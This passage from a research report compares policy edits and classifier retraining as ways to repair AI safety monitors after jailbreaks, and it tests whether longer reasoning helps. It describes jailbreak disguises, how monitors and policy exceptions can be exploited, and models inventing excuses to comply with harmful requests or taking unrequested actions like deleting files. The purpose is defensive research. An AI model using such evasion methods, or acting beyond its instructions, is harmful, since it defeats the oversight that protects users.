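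Companies can also share written repairs. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. They are meant to help developers turn safety requirements into working classifiers (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A company that runs the same model could paste in a shared rule against a new jailbreak without any training data. It would still have to test the rule, because its harmless traffic may look quite different from that of the company that wrote it. Publishing the exact wording would also help attackers look for the next gap.

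### Other monitors that accept a policy

NVIDIA now offers this too. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a monitor much smaller than OpenAI's, with 4 billion parameters, that also accepts images. By default it sorts content into fixed categories, but a developer can supply a policy instead and ask for brief reasoning before the verdict. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a question about taking dietary supplements to lower cholesterol would be unsafe under the default policy but is safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice. The sample policy first tells the model to ignore any policies it already knows, presumably because its built-in categories might otherwise influence the verdict. NVIDIA's earlier model also had two modes, and *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends the faster one for ordinary safety categories and says that reasoning improves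 performance on complex or new policies.

Older models can sometimes take a custom policy too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares ways of applying the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 uses its own list of harms unless the developer overrides the list in the prompt. Shieldstral, a newer model with 3 billion parameters, takes a policy as a normal part of its input. It scores one question at a time, so the study ran it ten times on each post, once for each type of harm, with a threshold of 0.5. With a monitor like this, new policy wording may shift the scores, and the threshold may then need adjusting, which is also a step in the retraining loop.

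Much of the recent work tries to keep the flexible policy while cutting the time spent reasoning. *AdaGuard* (October 2026) describes a monitor that receives a list of policies with each request and gives a separate verdict on each. It also predicts which verdicts will be difficult and writes out its reasoning only for those, which saves time when most of the policies plainly don't apply to the request. *LPG* (2026) found that monitors that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower than those that don't. Its own design moves much of the reasoning from written text into the model's internal computation.

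### The monitor in GPT-5.6

The same basic cascade, with fast topical classifiers in front of the safety reasoner, protects all three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI kept it for GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and gave the two smaller GPT-6 models the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have two kinds of topical classifier. One works from the model's activations, and the other is an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classifiers. The smallest model, Luna, has only the updated version. If any topical classifier flags a conversation, the conversation goes to the safety reasoner. This rule favours recall, because an attack has to get past every topical classifier to avoid the reasoner. It also sends the reasoner many harmless conversations, such as a student's questions about viruses, which it has to distinguish from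 attacks.

The reasoner classifies the answer under an entry in a taxonomy of threats, or under none, which allows finer decisions than a single verdict of safe or unsafe. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI blocks ordinary users from getting help with chaining several flaws into an attack, but can permit some of this work for vetted researchers. In biology, the restricted areas include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and scaling up a controlled process.

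For higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses activation classifiers that can pause an answer while Sol or Terra is writing it. Conversations that these classifiers flag also go to the safety reasoner.

Editing the reasoner's policy can only fix mistakes in conversations that the classifiers pass to it. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a request for an attack program as a question about a board game. If the topical classifiers flag the conversation but the reasoner misjudges the answer, better wording in the policy may fix the problem. If no classifier flags the conversation, the reasoner never reads it, and changing the policy makes no difference. The provider then has to retrain a classifier, or lower its threshold and send more traffic to the reasoner. Staff therefore need to find out which layer failed before they edit the policy.

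OpenAI seems to repair both layers. Four outside firms tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month before launch, and OpenAI says it used their findings to improve both its policy and the wider system. It doesn't say what share of the repairs were text edits.

### Checking before or after the user sees the answer

A monitor can work synchronously, with the user waiting for the verdict, or asynchronously, with the answer going out while the monitor is still working. Synchronous checks can stop harmful text before anyone reads it, but every second of reasoning delays the answer. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner synchronously for images and for its video generator Sora 2, where the monitor examines the output step by step and blocks unsafe material before it reaches the user. In some other settings, OpenAI runs the monitor asynchronously to keep the product fast, and steps in later if the monitor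 finds something unsafe.

As a compromise, GPT-5.6 streams text normally until its activation classifiers flag an answer, so only users whose answers are flagged have to wait.

Asynchronous checks work better against harms that take many exchanges. If a single answer contains the whole secret, as in the bookshop, a verdict that arrives ten seconds later is too late to stop that customer. But if a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, cutting off the conversation after the third prevents most of the help. GPT-6 Astra has an asynchronous monitor for a related problem, in which the model does things its user never asked for, such as deleting files. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. The monitor also can't pause conversations for some requests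 from outside software, because those requests carry no identifier linking them.

After a policy edit in a synchronous system, the next person who tries the jailbreak gets none of the answer. In an asynchronous system, they may get part of it, and the edit helps mainly because the monitor ends the conversation and the provider has a reason to act against the account.

### Other fixes that need no training

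Examples in a policy take up space, and a provider that has seen 500 jailbreaks can't put them all in a 600-token text. One way round this is to store the examples separately and retrieve only the relevant ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this under the name Guard Few-shot. It works as follows:

1. The provider observes a jailbreak.
2. A language model writes variants of it that ask for other harmful things. In the study, it made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
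3. Another model turns each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
4. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the five stored attacks whose embeddings are closest to it.
5. It places these five in the prompt of the safety model that screens users' requests, as examples of jailbreaks.
6. The safety model judges the new prompt with the examples in view.

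The provider repairs a gap by adding the new attack and its variants to the store. The safety model's weights don't change, and its prompt stays the same length as the store grows. Retrieval is the weak point, because if a new disguise changes the wording so much that the closest stored attacks are unrelated, the safety model gets five unhelpful examples. The method reduced the success of both known attacks and new variants, though by less than retraining the safety model on the same material did.

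Peng and colleagues also tested two cruder fixes. In the first, a language model writes search patterns that match the text of known attacks, tries them on harmless prompts, and refines them until they catch the attacks with few false positives. The patterns did very well on the kind of attack they were written for and much worse on variants, as expected of a method that matches only characters. In the second, a language model writes a short passage that the system adds to the end of each user's prompt before the main model reads it. The language model revises the passage until the known attacks fail and similar harmless prompts still work.

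A provider can also write a rule into the main model's system message. OpenAI does this for GPT-5.6 when the model operates a computer on someone's behalf. The message contains a policy on which actions need the user's confirmation, such as making payments or sending important messages, and OpenAI trained the model to follow whatever version of the policy is in the message. OpenAI says one advantage is that it can update the policy quickly if it discovers a problem. Developers can also supply their own version, so a bank and a games company can require different confirmations.

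This policy guards mainly against mistakes by the model, but a provider could add a rule against a new jailbreak in the same place. Such a rule is probably weaker than one in a monitor's policy, because the attacker is writing to the same model that reads the rule, and many jailbreaks are designed to make that model disregard its instructions. A separate monitor at least judges an existing answer instead of trying to fulfil a request.

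### Policies that the main model learns in training

OpenAI's main models also reason about safety policies, but they learn those policies during training, an approach OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. When someone asks a risky question, the model can think about what its policy permits before it answers, but it relies on what it learned in training instead of reading a policy document. Editing the document therefore doesn't change the model's behaviour until OpenAI trains it again.

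Both kinds of model reason at test time, but only the monitor can be repaired quickly, because its policy is in the input, where an engineer can change it in minutes. The other model's policy is in its weights, so changing it takes another round of training, as with a classifier, but on a far larger model that also has to keep all its other abilities.

After an edit, the monitor and the main model may be following different versions of the same policy. This does little harm when the edit tightens a rule. The main model keeps writing answers that the new rule forbids, and the monitor blocks those it catches. Protection against the new jailbreak then depends on the monitor alone, because the main model hasn't been trained to refuse. The mismatch causes more trouble when the edit loosens a rule. If OpenAI relaxes the monitor's policy a month after launch, the main model may keep refusing requests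 that the new text allows, and users will see no improvement until the next round of training.

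## Does an edited policy block new attacks as well as a retrained classifier?

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of policy editing and classifier retraining. Such a test would take one new jailbreak, fix it separately with each method, and then attack both repaired systems. Both fixes would start from the same few examples and have to stay under the same false-positive rate. The nearest studies compare retraining against stored examples, test written rules without a retrained classifier for comparison, or measure how well monitors apply unfamiliar policies to ordinary conversations.

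### Three tests of a fix

Suppose the bookshop has just stopped its chatbot from giving away novels' endings as answers to crossword clues. The easiest test of the fix is to repeat the reported attack with other novels. A harder test uses variants, such as an anagram or a quiz question. The hardest uses an unrelated attack, such as asking the chatbot to draft a sequel that reveals which characters survived. A fix can do well on the first test and fail the other two.

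Results from Sangfor's retrained classifier show how large the differences can be. In their first round, Ming and colleagues trained it on harmful requests written in classical Chinese. These are its F1 scores before and after that round:

| Test set | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical Chinese, from customer traffic | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Classical Chinese, from a published attack method | 74.8 | 94.0 |
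| Role-play | 84.1 | 86.8 |
| Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 57.4 |

Retraining helped against the family of attacks it targeted but did little against others. The published attack method wasn't used in training, so it counts as a variant, and the classifier improved on it almost as much as on the customer traffic. Its score on mathematical disguises didn't improve. Four more rounds on other threats raised that score only to 68.7, and a round targeting mathematical disguises then raised it to 97.0.

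*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds absent from its training. The study's own classifier, which trains on new attacks as they arrive, blocked all of them after a median of two updates.

### The Rapid Response study

In November 2024 Peng and colleagues compared five quick fixes on six published jailbreak strategies and on a variant of each that the defences never saw in advance. Some of the strategies disguise the request, for example by encoding it or hiding it in a document that the model has to complete. Others lead the model towards the request over several messages, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. The variant of an encoding attack, for instance, uses a different code.

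The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open models. An older version of Llama Guard screened each prompt before it reached the main model. Each defence was given a few successful examples of every strategy, sometimes only one, and was then tested on the same strategies with new harmful requests.

All five fixes rely on generated variants of the observed jailbreaks, which the study calls proliferation. Many of the 1,000 attempts for each strategy were flawed. One prompt, meant as a request for instructions to build a bomb, became a request for a device to warn a community of emergencies. The defences still learned from these prompts as if they were jailbreaks.

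Three of the fixes change only text: search patterns, a passage added to the user's prompt, and the examples Guard Few-shot retrieves. The other two train a model. Guard Fine-tuning retrains the safety model on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks, nearly all generated, and an equal number of harmless prompts. The Embedding method trains a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of similar material.

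Peng and colleagues present most of the results as charts, so the table describes them mainly in words:

| Method | Known attacks | Unseen variants | Refusals of harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard Fine-tuning | Success rate cut more than 240-fold | Cut more than 15-fold, the best result | Smallest increase |
| Search patterns | Cut more than 15-fold | Much weaker than on known attacks | Increase |
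| Embedding | Reduced | Much weaker than on known attacks | Increase |
| Guard Few-shot | Reduced | Holds up better than patterns or Embedding | Increase |
| Passage added to the prompt | Reduced | Sometimes better than on known attacks | Increase |

The figures for Guard Fine-tuning come from a single example of each strategy. If 1,000 known attacks and 1,000 variants had succeeded before the repair, about 4 of the known attacks (a 99.6% reduction) and about 64 of the variants (a 93.6% reduction) would still succeed afterwards. Both reductions are large, but variants would succeed 16 times as often as known attacks, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

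Most of the benefit of retraining came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues retrained the safety model on one observed jailbreak per strategy, repeated to fill the dataset, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over known attacks and variants. With 1,000 attempts to generate more examples, about 1.3% succeeded. Adding a passage to the prompt worked better than retraining when there were no generated examples, but it hardly improved with more of them. Retraining also worked better when a stronger model wrote the examples, by about 40% between the weakest and strongest models, though not every increase in model strength helped.

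The result on harmless requests probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the harmless examples used for training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the safety model had probably never been trained on WildChat before, so part of the gain may come from adapting to WildChat requests in particular. The study also didn't test unrelated attacks, since each defence had been given an example of every strategy it faced.

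### Examples in the prompt are not a policy

Of the five fixes, Guard Few-shot is the most like a policy edit, since it changes only the safety model's input. It performed worse than retraining, but this is weak evidence against policy edits. Guard Few-shot gives the safety model five attacks without explaining what makes them attacks, so the model has to infer what they have in common. The retrained version learns from thousands, and a written rule states the common feature directly. The safety model in the study was also small, gave its verdict without reasoning first, and saw only the prompt. A reasoning monitor that reads the answer can check it for forbidden content, however odd the question is.

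*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent defence that keeps one store of past jailbreaks and another of written summaries of attack strategies, which it collects from research papers. A general-purpose model, GPT-4.1 mini, does the judging, and the stores can be updated without training.

In one experiment, Chang and colleagues started with empty stores, and the system added a prompt only when its check on prompts missed a jailbreak that its check on answers caught. After about 90 attacks, the prompt check caught 80% of jailbreaks, up from 3.3%. For attacks that reuse a fixed template, a few stored examples were enough to catch nearly all of them. The system did much worse against attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, because the new versions no longer resemble the stored ones.

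The written summaries seem to make up for some of this. In a separate experiment with both stores full, Chang and colleagues replaced words in the attacks to make them look less like the stored prompts. More attacks got past the comparison with stored prompts, but the overall share caught at the prompt stage rose slightly, so the check against the summaries must have caught them. This is modest evidence that a description of an attack covers more variants than examples of it do.

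With full stores, the system caught 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at one small model, compared with 72% for Llama Guard 4. But it wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 wasn't retrained on these attacks, so we can't tell from this comparison which approach is better.

### Rules written after an attack

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) comes closest to testing policy edits against jailbreaks. In its system, when a jailbreak succeeds, a language model describes how the request was disguised, leaving out the harmful topic, and stores a rule of the form "if a request uses this disguise, respond in this way". For each later prompt, the system decides which known disguise the prompt uses, if any. It then retrieves at most two matching rules, decides whether to refuse, and adds that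 decision to the main model's instructions.

Hu and Hooi tested four kinds of jailbreak, starting each time with no rules and sending the attacks in batches of 20. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch. They also compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by a language model. The written-rules column includes attacks that arrived before there was a rule.

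| Kind of attack | No defence | Written rules | Fixed examples of refusals | Fresh analysis of each request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested role-play | 14.6 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Request disguised as code | 57.0 | 1.4 | 23 | 4 |
| Request rewritten inside another task | 27.0 | 1.1 | 43 | 2 |
| Flipped text | 30.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The written rules did far better than the examples on two kinds of attack and slightly worse on the other two. The comparison was uneven, however, because only the rules were changed in response to the attacks.

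More surprisingly, AegisLLM (last column) did about as well as the written rules, even though it keeps no record of past requests. It uses several copies of a language model to examine each request. Careful analysis of each request may therefore matter as much as having a rule about the latest attack. New rules clearly did matter within Hu and Hooi's own system, because the same attacks kept succeeding when the system could not add any.

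Each run contained only one kind of attack, so these results mostly cover the reported attack used with new requests. Hu and Hooi also report that the defence still worked against an attack that combined several disguises to avoid triggering a rule. They didn't measure whether rules about one kind of attack help against another.

The rules also increased wrongful refusals. Hu and Hooi tested the system on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer. It wrongly refused 3.6% of them with no rules and 9.6% with the rules from all four kinds of attack, although Hu and Hooi write in their abstract that the defence does not increase such refusals. They attribute the increase to the step that identifies disguises, which mistakes some of these requests for attacks. However, these mistakes lead to refusals only when there is a rule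 for them to trigger.

This problem is likely whenever a rule describes a disguise, because people also use role-play, code and puzzles for harmless purposes. The bookshop's final rule instead described the harm, forbidding any answer that reveals an ending "in any form". Such a rule can cover disguises that nobody has reported yet, including the sequel, provided the monitor recognises the ending. A rule about crosswords would be easier to apply but would not catch the sequel.

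### How accurately do monitors apply a written policy?

A policy edit works only if the monitor applies the new text correctly. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss-safeguard using the internal test that requires correct verdicts under several policies at once, a set of moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a public set of questions that people asked an open-source chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct (%) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
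| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

OpenAI fine-tuned the gpt-oss-safeguard models from the two general models at the bottom. The safeguard models scored 12 to 14 points higher than the general ones when they had to apply several policies, but only about 3 to 4 points higher on the two older sets. The smaller safeguard model did as well as the larger one on both older sets. Even Safety Reasoner got at least one policy wrong on nearly half of the texts in the internal test.

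None of the models in the table is a traditional classifier. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, but it gives no figures. A likely reason is that a large set of labels records thousands of decisions about borderline cases, far more than fit in a policy of a few hundred words. The bookshop's staff might agree on which hints give an ending away without being able to say how strong a hint has to be. A classifier could learn that threshold from 10,000 labelled hints.

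Proliferation doesn't fully replace human labels. It can turn one jailbreak into 1,000 training examples, but they are all variants of the same original, so they probably carry much less information than 1,000 separate cases that people have judged.

### Policies the monitor has never seen

Since a repair gives the monitor a policy it hasn't read before, tests on unfamiliar policies are especially relevant. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote 1,000 conversations with the help of language models and paired each with three policies. The first policy has about 16 rules that apply independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. The third has about 33 rules that rely on invented concepts, so a monitor can't fall back on what it learned about safety in training. The monitor has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually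 five to seven of them. The table gives the percentage of lists that were completely correct:

| Monitor | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

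This scoring is strict. If errors on different rules are independent, a monitor that judges each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time gets all 16 right only about 52% of the time. In practice, a monitor that finds five of six broken rules would still block the answer. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may also do better.

But strict scoring doesn't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard's score collapsed on the second kind of policy. Zhang and colleagues also pooled the rules from the monitor's lists and the correct lists, and 52% appeared on only one of the two.

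That collapse matters for repairs because edits often create this kind of dependency. The bookshop's fix included the words "E1 overrides every S rule". Zhang and colleagues examined errors on such policies and found that models often apply an exception because one phrase seems to call for it, and overlook other parts of the conversation that rule it out. An attacker could presumably supply such a phrase on purpose.

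Giving gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with its relevant context, raised its score on the second kind of policy from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 gained much less overall from the same change. So a provider that uses a monitor the size of gpt-oss-safeguard may do better to run an urgent new rule as a separate check than to add it to a long policy.

*SingGuard* tests how well a monitor follows a policy that contradicts its usual standards. SingGuard's best version correctly judged about 72% of content that is normally forbidden but that the current policy allows. It correctly judged only 57% of content that is normally allowed but that the policy forbids, compared with 38% for an ordinary model of similar size. The best version therefore let through 43% of the newly forbidden content, which is worrying for edits that ban something new. This matters less for the many jailbreaks that only disguise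 content that was already forbidden, because the policy then agrees with the monitor's usual standards.

Scores on custom policies also depend heavily on the choice of test. *LPG* warns that DynaGuard has probably adapted to the wording of DynaBench, the collection of policies and conversations that accompanied its training, and DynaGuard's very low scores in the table above fit that suspicion. Zhang and colleagues object that many DynaBench rules resemble "Never use emojis", so the benchmark partly measures general instruction-following. *UniGuard* (2026) uses PolicyGuardBench, in which the monitor reads a policy and a record of an AI agent's actions and decides whether the agent broke the policy. None of these benchmarks edits a policy in response to a jailbreak and then measures which attacks still get through.

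### When should each route win?

With only a few examples, a text fix should usually work better than retraining. In the Rapid Response study, adding a passage to the prompt beat retraining when there were no generated examples, which fits OpenAI's advice on when to use policy reasoning. With thousands of generated examples, retraining beat every text fix tested. Sangfor's system generates and checks about 4,000 examples in eight hours, so the advantage of a text fix may not last long. With tens of thousands of good human labels, a trained classifier is probably more accurate.

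A subtle rule can favour either a policy edit or a retrained classifier. OpenAI recommends reasoning for nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle poorly, but suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. These recommendations can both be right, depending on whether people can put the distinction into words. An edit should work well if staff can explain the distinction in two sentences and illustrate it with two examples, but labelled examples will convey it better if it rests on many small judgements. With a monitor like gpt-oss-safeguard, an edit that relies on exceptions to other rules is risky unless the new rule gets its own check.

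If attackers change their methods every few days, the provider will need frequent repairs, and editing the policy takes less work each time than retraining the classifier. Retraining is worth the work when a jailbreak stays in circulation for months, and it also gave the best measured protection against close variants. If the provider edits the policy first, the edited monitor can also label examples for retraining the classifier. People would need to check a sample of those labels, or the classifier will learn the monitor's mistakes.

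Sangfor's results suggest that retraining helps very little against unrelated new attacks. A policy edit might help more if it describes the harm without specifying how an attack disguises it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

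## Does longer reasoning make a monitor harder to fool?

If a customer gets the bookshop's chatbot to give away an ending in a simple letter code, a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may let the answer through because the coded text doesn't resemble anything it was trained to block. A reasoning monitor can decode the text, find that it names the murderer, and check that against the rule about endings. It writes out each step, so it seems natural to expect that a monitor with room to write more would be harder to fool.

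If longer reasoning makes a monitor harder to fool, providers have another repair that needs no training. For example, an engineer could raise gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort as soon as a jailbreak appears. However, most of the relevant experiments tested models that answer users, which is a different job from a monitor's.

### OpenAI's experiments with o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much computation the models used for reasoning and how much effort the attacker made, for example by using longer prompts or more attempts. They didn't train the models against these attacks.

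Many of the tasks were artificial, so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two tags. The attacker wrote the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning drove the attacker's success rate towards zero on most of these tasks.

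On requests for harmful help, more reasoning clearly helped against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks. But when another language model kept rewriting each request, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for information that also has harmless uses. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a request may not break OpenAI's policy. They compare the problem to a loophole in the law, which a judge can't fix by thinking longer. If a monitor's policy had such a loophole, the remedy would be to edit the policy.

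Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

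The highest level doubled the attacker's work, which is useful but won't stop someone willing to make 23 attempts. On prompts from other levels, there was little further gain after level 3. Each figure in the bottom row comes from 80 prompts, so each of the top three levels differs from the next by about one prompt.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Some prompts made the models, especially o1-mini, reason less than usual, which left them easier to fool. A provider can at least watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops, though these may have been the hardest cases.

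### A reply using open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, July 2025). They set the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer at once if it reached its limit, and added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it finished early.

With the longest reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in a document, up from 35% with the shortest. It also withheld a secret contained in its prompt in about 80% of attacks, up from 60%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. These results match OpenAI's finding that reasoning helps most when the model has a clear instruction to follow.

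These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues looked for harmful or secret text in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made the results worse on all three tests. If each token has even a small chance *p* of containing something the attacker wants, and the chances are independent, the probability that it appears somewhere in *L* tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)^L

If *p* is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The leak matters little if users see only whether their answer was blocked, but attackers who could read the monitor's reasoning would learn why each attempt failed.

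Longer reasoning was also riskier when models could call outside software while they reasoned. In a simulation, one model avoided every unsafe call with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of them with 8,000. A monitor that only reads and returns a verdict doesn't carry this risk because it makes no such calls.

### Reasoning about a disguise the model can't read

In one of OpenAI's experiments, an attacker slightly altered photographs to make a model misidentify them. More reasoning cut the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that extra reasoning helps only if training has prepared the model to understand the kind of material the attack contains.

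In tests on InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that accepts images, longer reasoning barely helped against altered images until researchers retrained the part of the model that reads images to withstand such changes. After that, longer reasoning helped significantly. In one example, a photograph of a weevil, the original model's reasoning mentioned the insect's snout four times but concluded that there wasn't one, which led to a wrong answer. The retrained model's reasoning noted the snout 28 times.

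The same probably applies to text, although McDonald and colleagues tested only attacks on images. A monitor that can't read a language or a code will gain little from reasoning about it for longer. In that case the provider needs to retrain the monitor or replace it with a more capable one.

### Self-jailbreaking

Reasoning can also lead a model to give a harmful answer when nobody is attacking it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that learned to reason by training on subjects such as maths and code. Given a harmful request, the models often invented an innocent purpose for it. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped.

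The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and included smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and NVIDIA's Nemotron. Yong and Bach gave them 313 plainly harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. They invented excuses in the reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so the excuses explain only part of the increase. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had also recognised in its reasoning that the request was harmful.

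To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach regenerated individual sentences until the excuse was gone and compared the model's activations. The sentences with excuses shifted the activations toward lower perceived harm and greater compliance, while the replacements had almost no effect.

A little safety training largely solved the problem. Yong and Bach retrained one 7-billion-parameter model with 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety added to its 1,000 science and puzzle examples. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was no worse at maths and science. In about 37% of its safe answers, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. OpenAI already trains its main models to reason about safety policies, so the high rates in this study shouldn't be applied to them.

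Reasoning still helps some newer user-facing models more than others. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort protected OpenAI's GPT models against one type of attack but had inconsistent or harmful effects on several other models.

### What changes when a model only judges

Yong and Bach also asked the same models whether each request was safe. They labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, including many they would have helped with. This is encouraging for monitors, which don't have to fulfil requests and so have less reason to justify them. However, the requests were undisguised, and all of them were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

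The results on planted instructions probably carry over best to monitors. Longer reasoning should help a monitor disregard instructions that an attacker plants in the conversation, but even with 16,000 tokens of reasoning, QwQ-32B failed to ignore about a quarter of them. The attacker can also supply a cover story, so the monitor doesn't have to invent one.

Results on harmful requests carry over less well to monitors. A model that answers users must recognise the harm and refuse, while a monitor only has to recognise it, and it often has a finished answer to check.

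### Direct tests of reasoning monitors

The clearest comparison of different reasoning lengths comes from NVIDIA. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter model on the same safety data. One version gave only a verdict, and others first wrote reasoning of various lengths. The table gives their average F1 scores out of 100:

| Reasoning before the verdict | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
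| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| One sentence (about 15 tokens) | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Full length (about 300 tokens) | 84.1 | 87.8 |

On the standard tests, reasoning raised scores by less than one point, and a single sentence of it was enough to get the full gain. On custom policies, some of which contradicted what the model had learned in training, full-length reasoning raised scores by 3.3 points, compared with 0.9 for a single sentence. Reasoning also reduced the need for training data. A version trained on 500 examples with reasoning scored 86.4 on custom policies, higher than the verdict-only version trained on the full dataset.

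Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found that reasoning gave no benefit on standard tests. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning, and it scored 81.4 either way. When the model generated its reasoning again, its verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, and Na concludes that it had usually settled on a verdict before it began to write. The equal scores are stronger evidence that reasoning didn't help, because sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. Na limits the claim to small models that learned to reason from examples, and expects reasoning to help more when a policy takes several steps to apply.

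Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they ran GPT-5.5 at low and very high effort on their three kinds of policy. Extra effort made little difference when the rules were independent. It added 5.5 points when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points when they used invented concepts. These gains are on a score that also accepts nearly correct lists of broken rules. Even at the highest effort, GPT-5.5 made some simple mistakes, such as treating a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed.

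A monitor may not need to write out its reasoning to get these benefits. On two tests of custom policies, *LPG*, which reasons mostly internally, outscored monitors that write out their reasoning, though it had trained on material similar to one of the tests.

Reasoning helped more against disguised requests. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-20b as an ordinary judge and as a reasoning judge. On the two kinds of attack that the ordinary judge handled worst, reasoning raised recall from 36% to 47% and from 39% to 52%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the version OpenAI trained to apply written policies, caught 89% and 79% of these attacks, so training for the task mattered much more than reasoning alone.

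All these tests used fixed sets of content. The best way to find out whether longer reasoning makes a monitor harder to fool would be to let attackers adapt to the same monitor at several reasoning lengths, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Confident mistakes

Reasoning can also make a monitor miss more harmful content when false positives must be kept rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 study at Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tested a safety model with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning improved the model's overall accuracy. But when the threshold was set to block no more than 1% of harmless content, the model caught 13.8% of harmful content with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

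This happens because reasoning pushes the model's scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. As one model reasoned about a harmless message, the probability it gave to "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Raising the threshold normally removes doubtful blocks first, but it can't remove a mistaken block that scores as high as a correct one without removing the correct one too.

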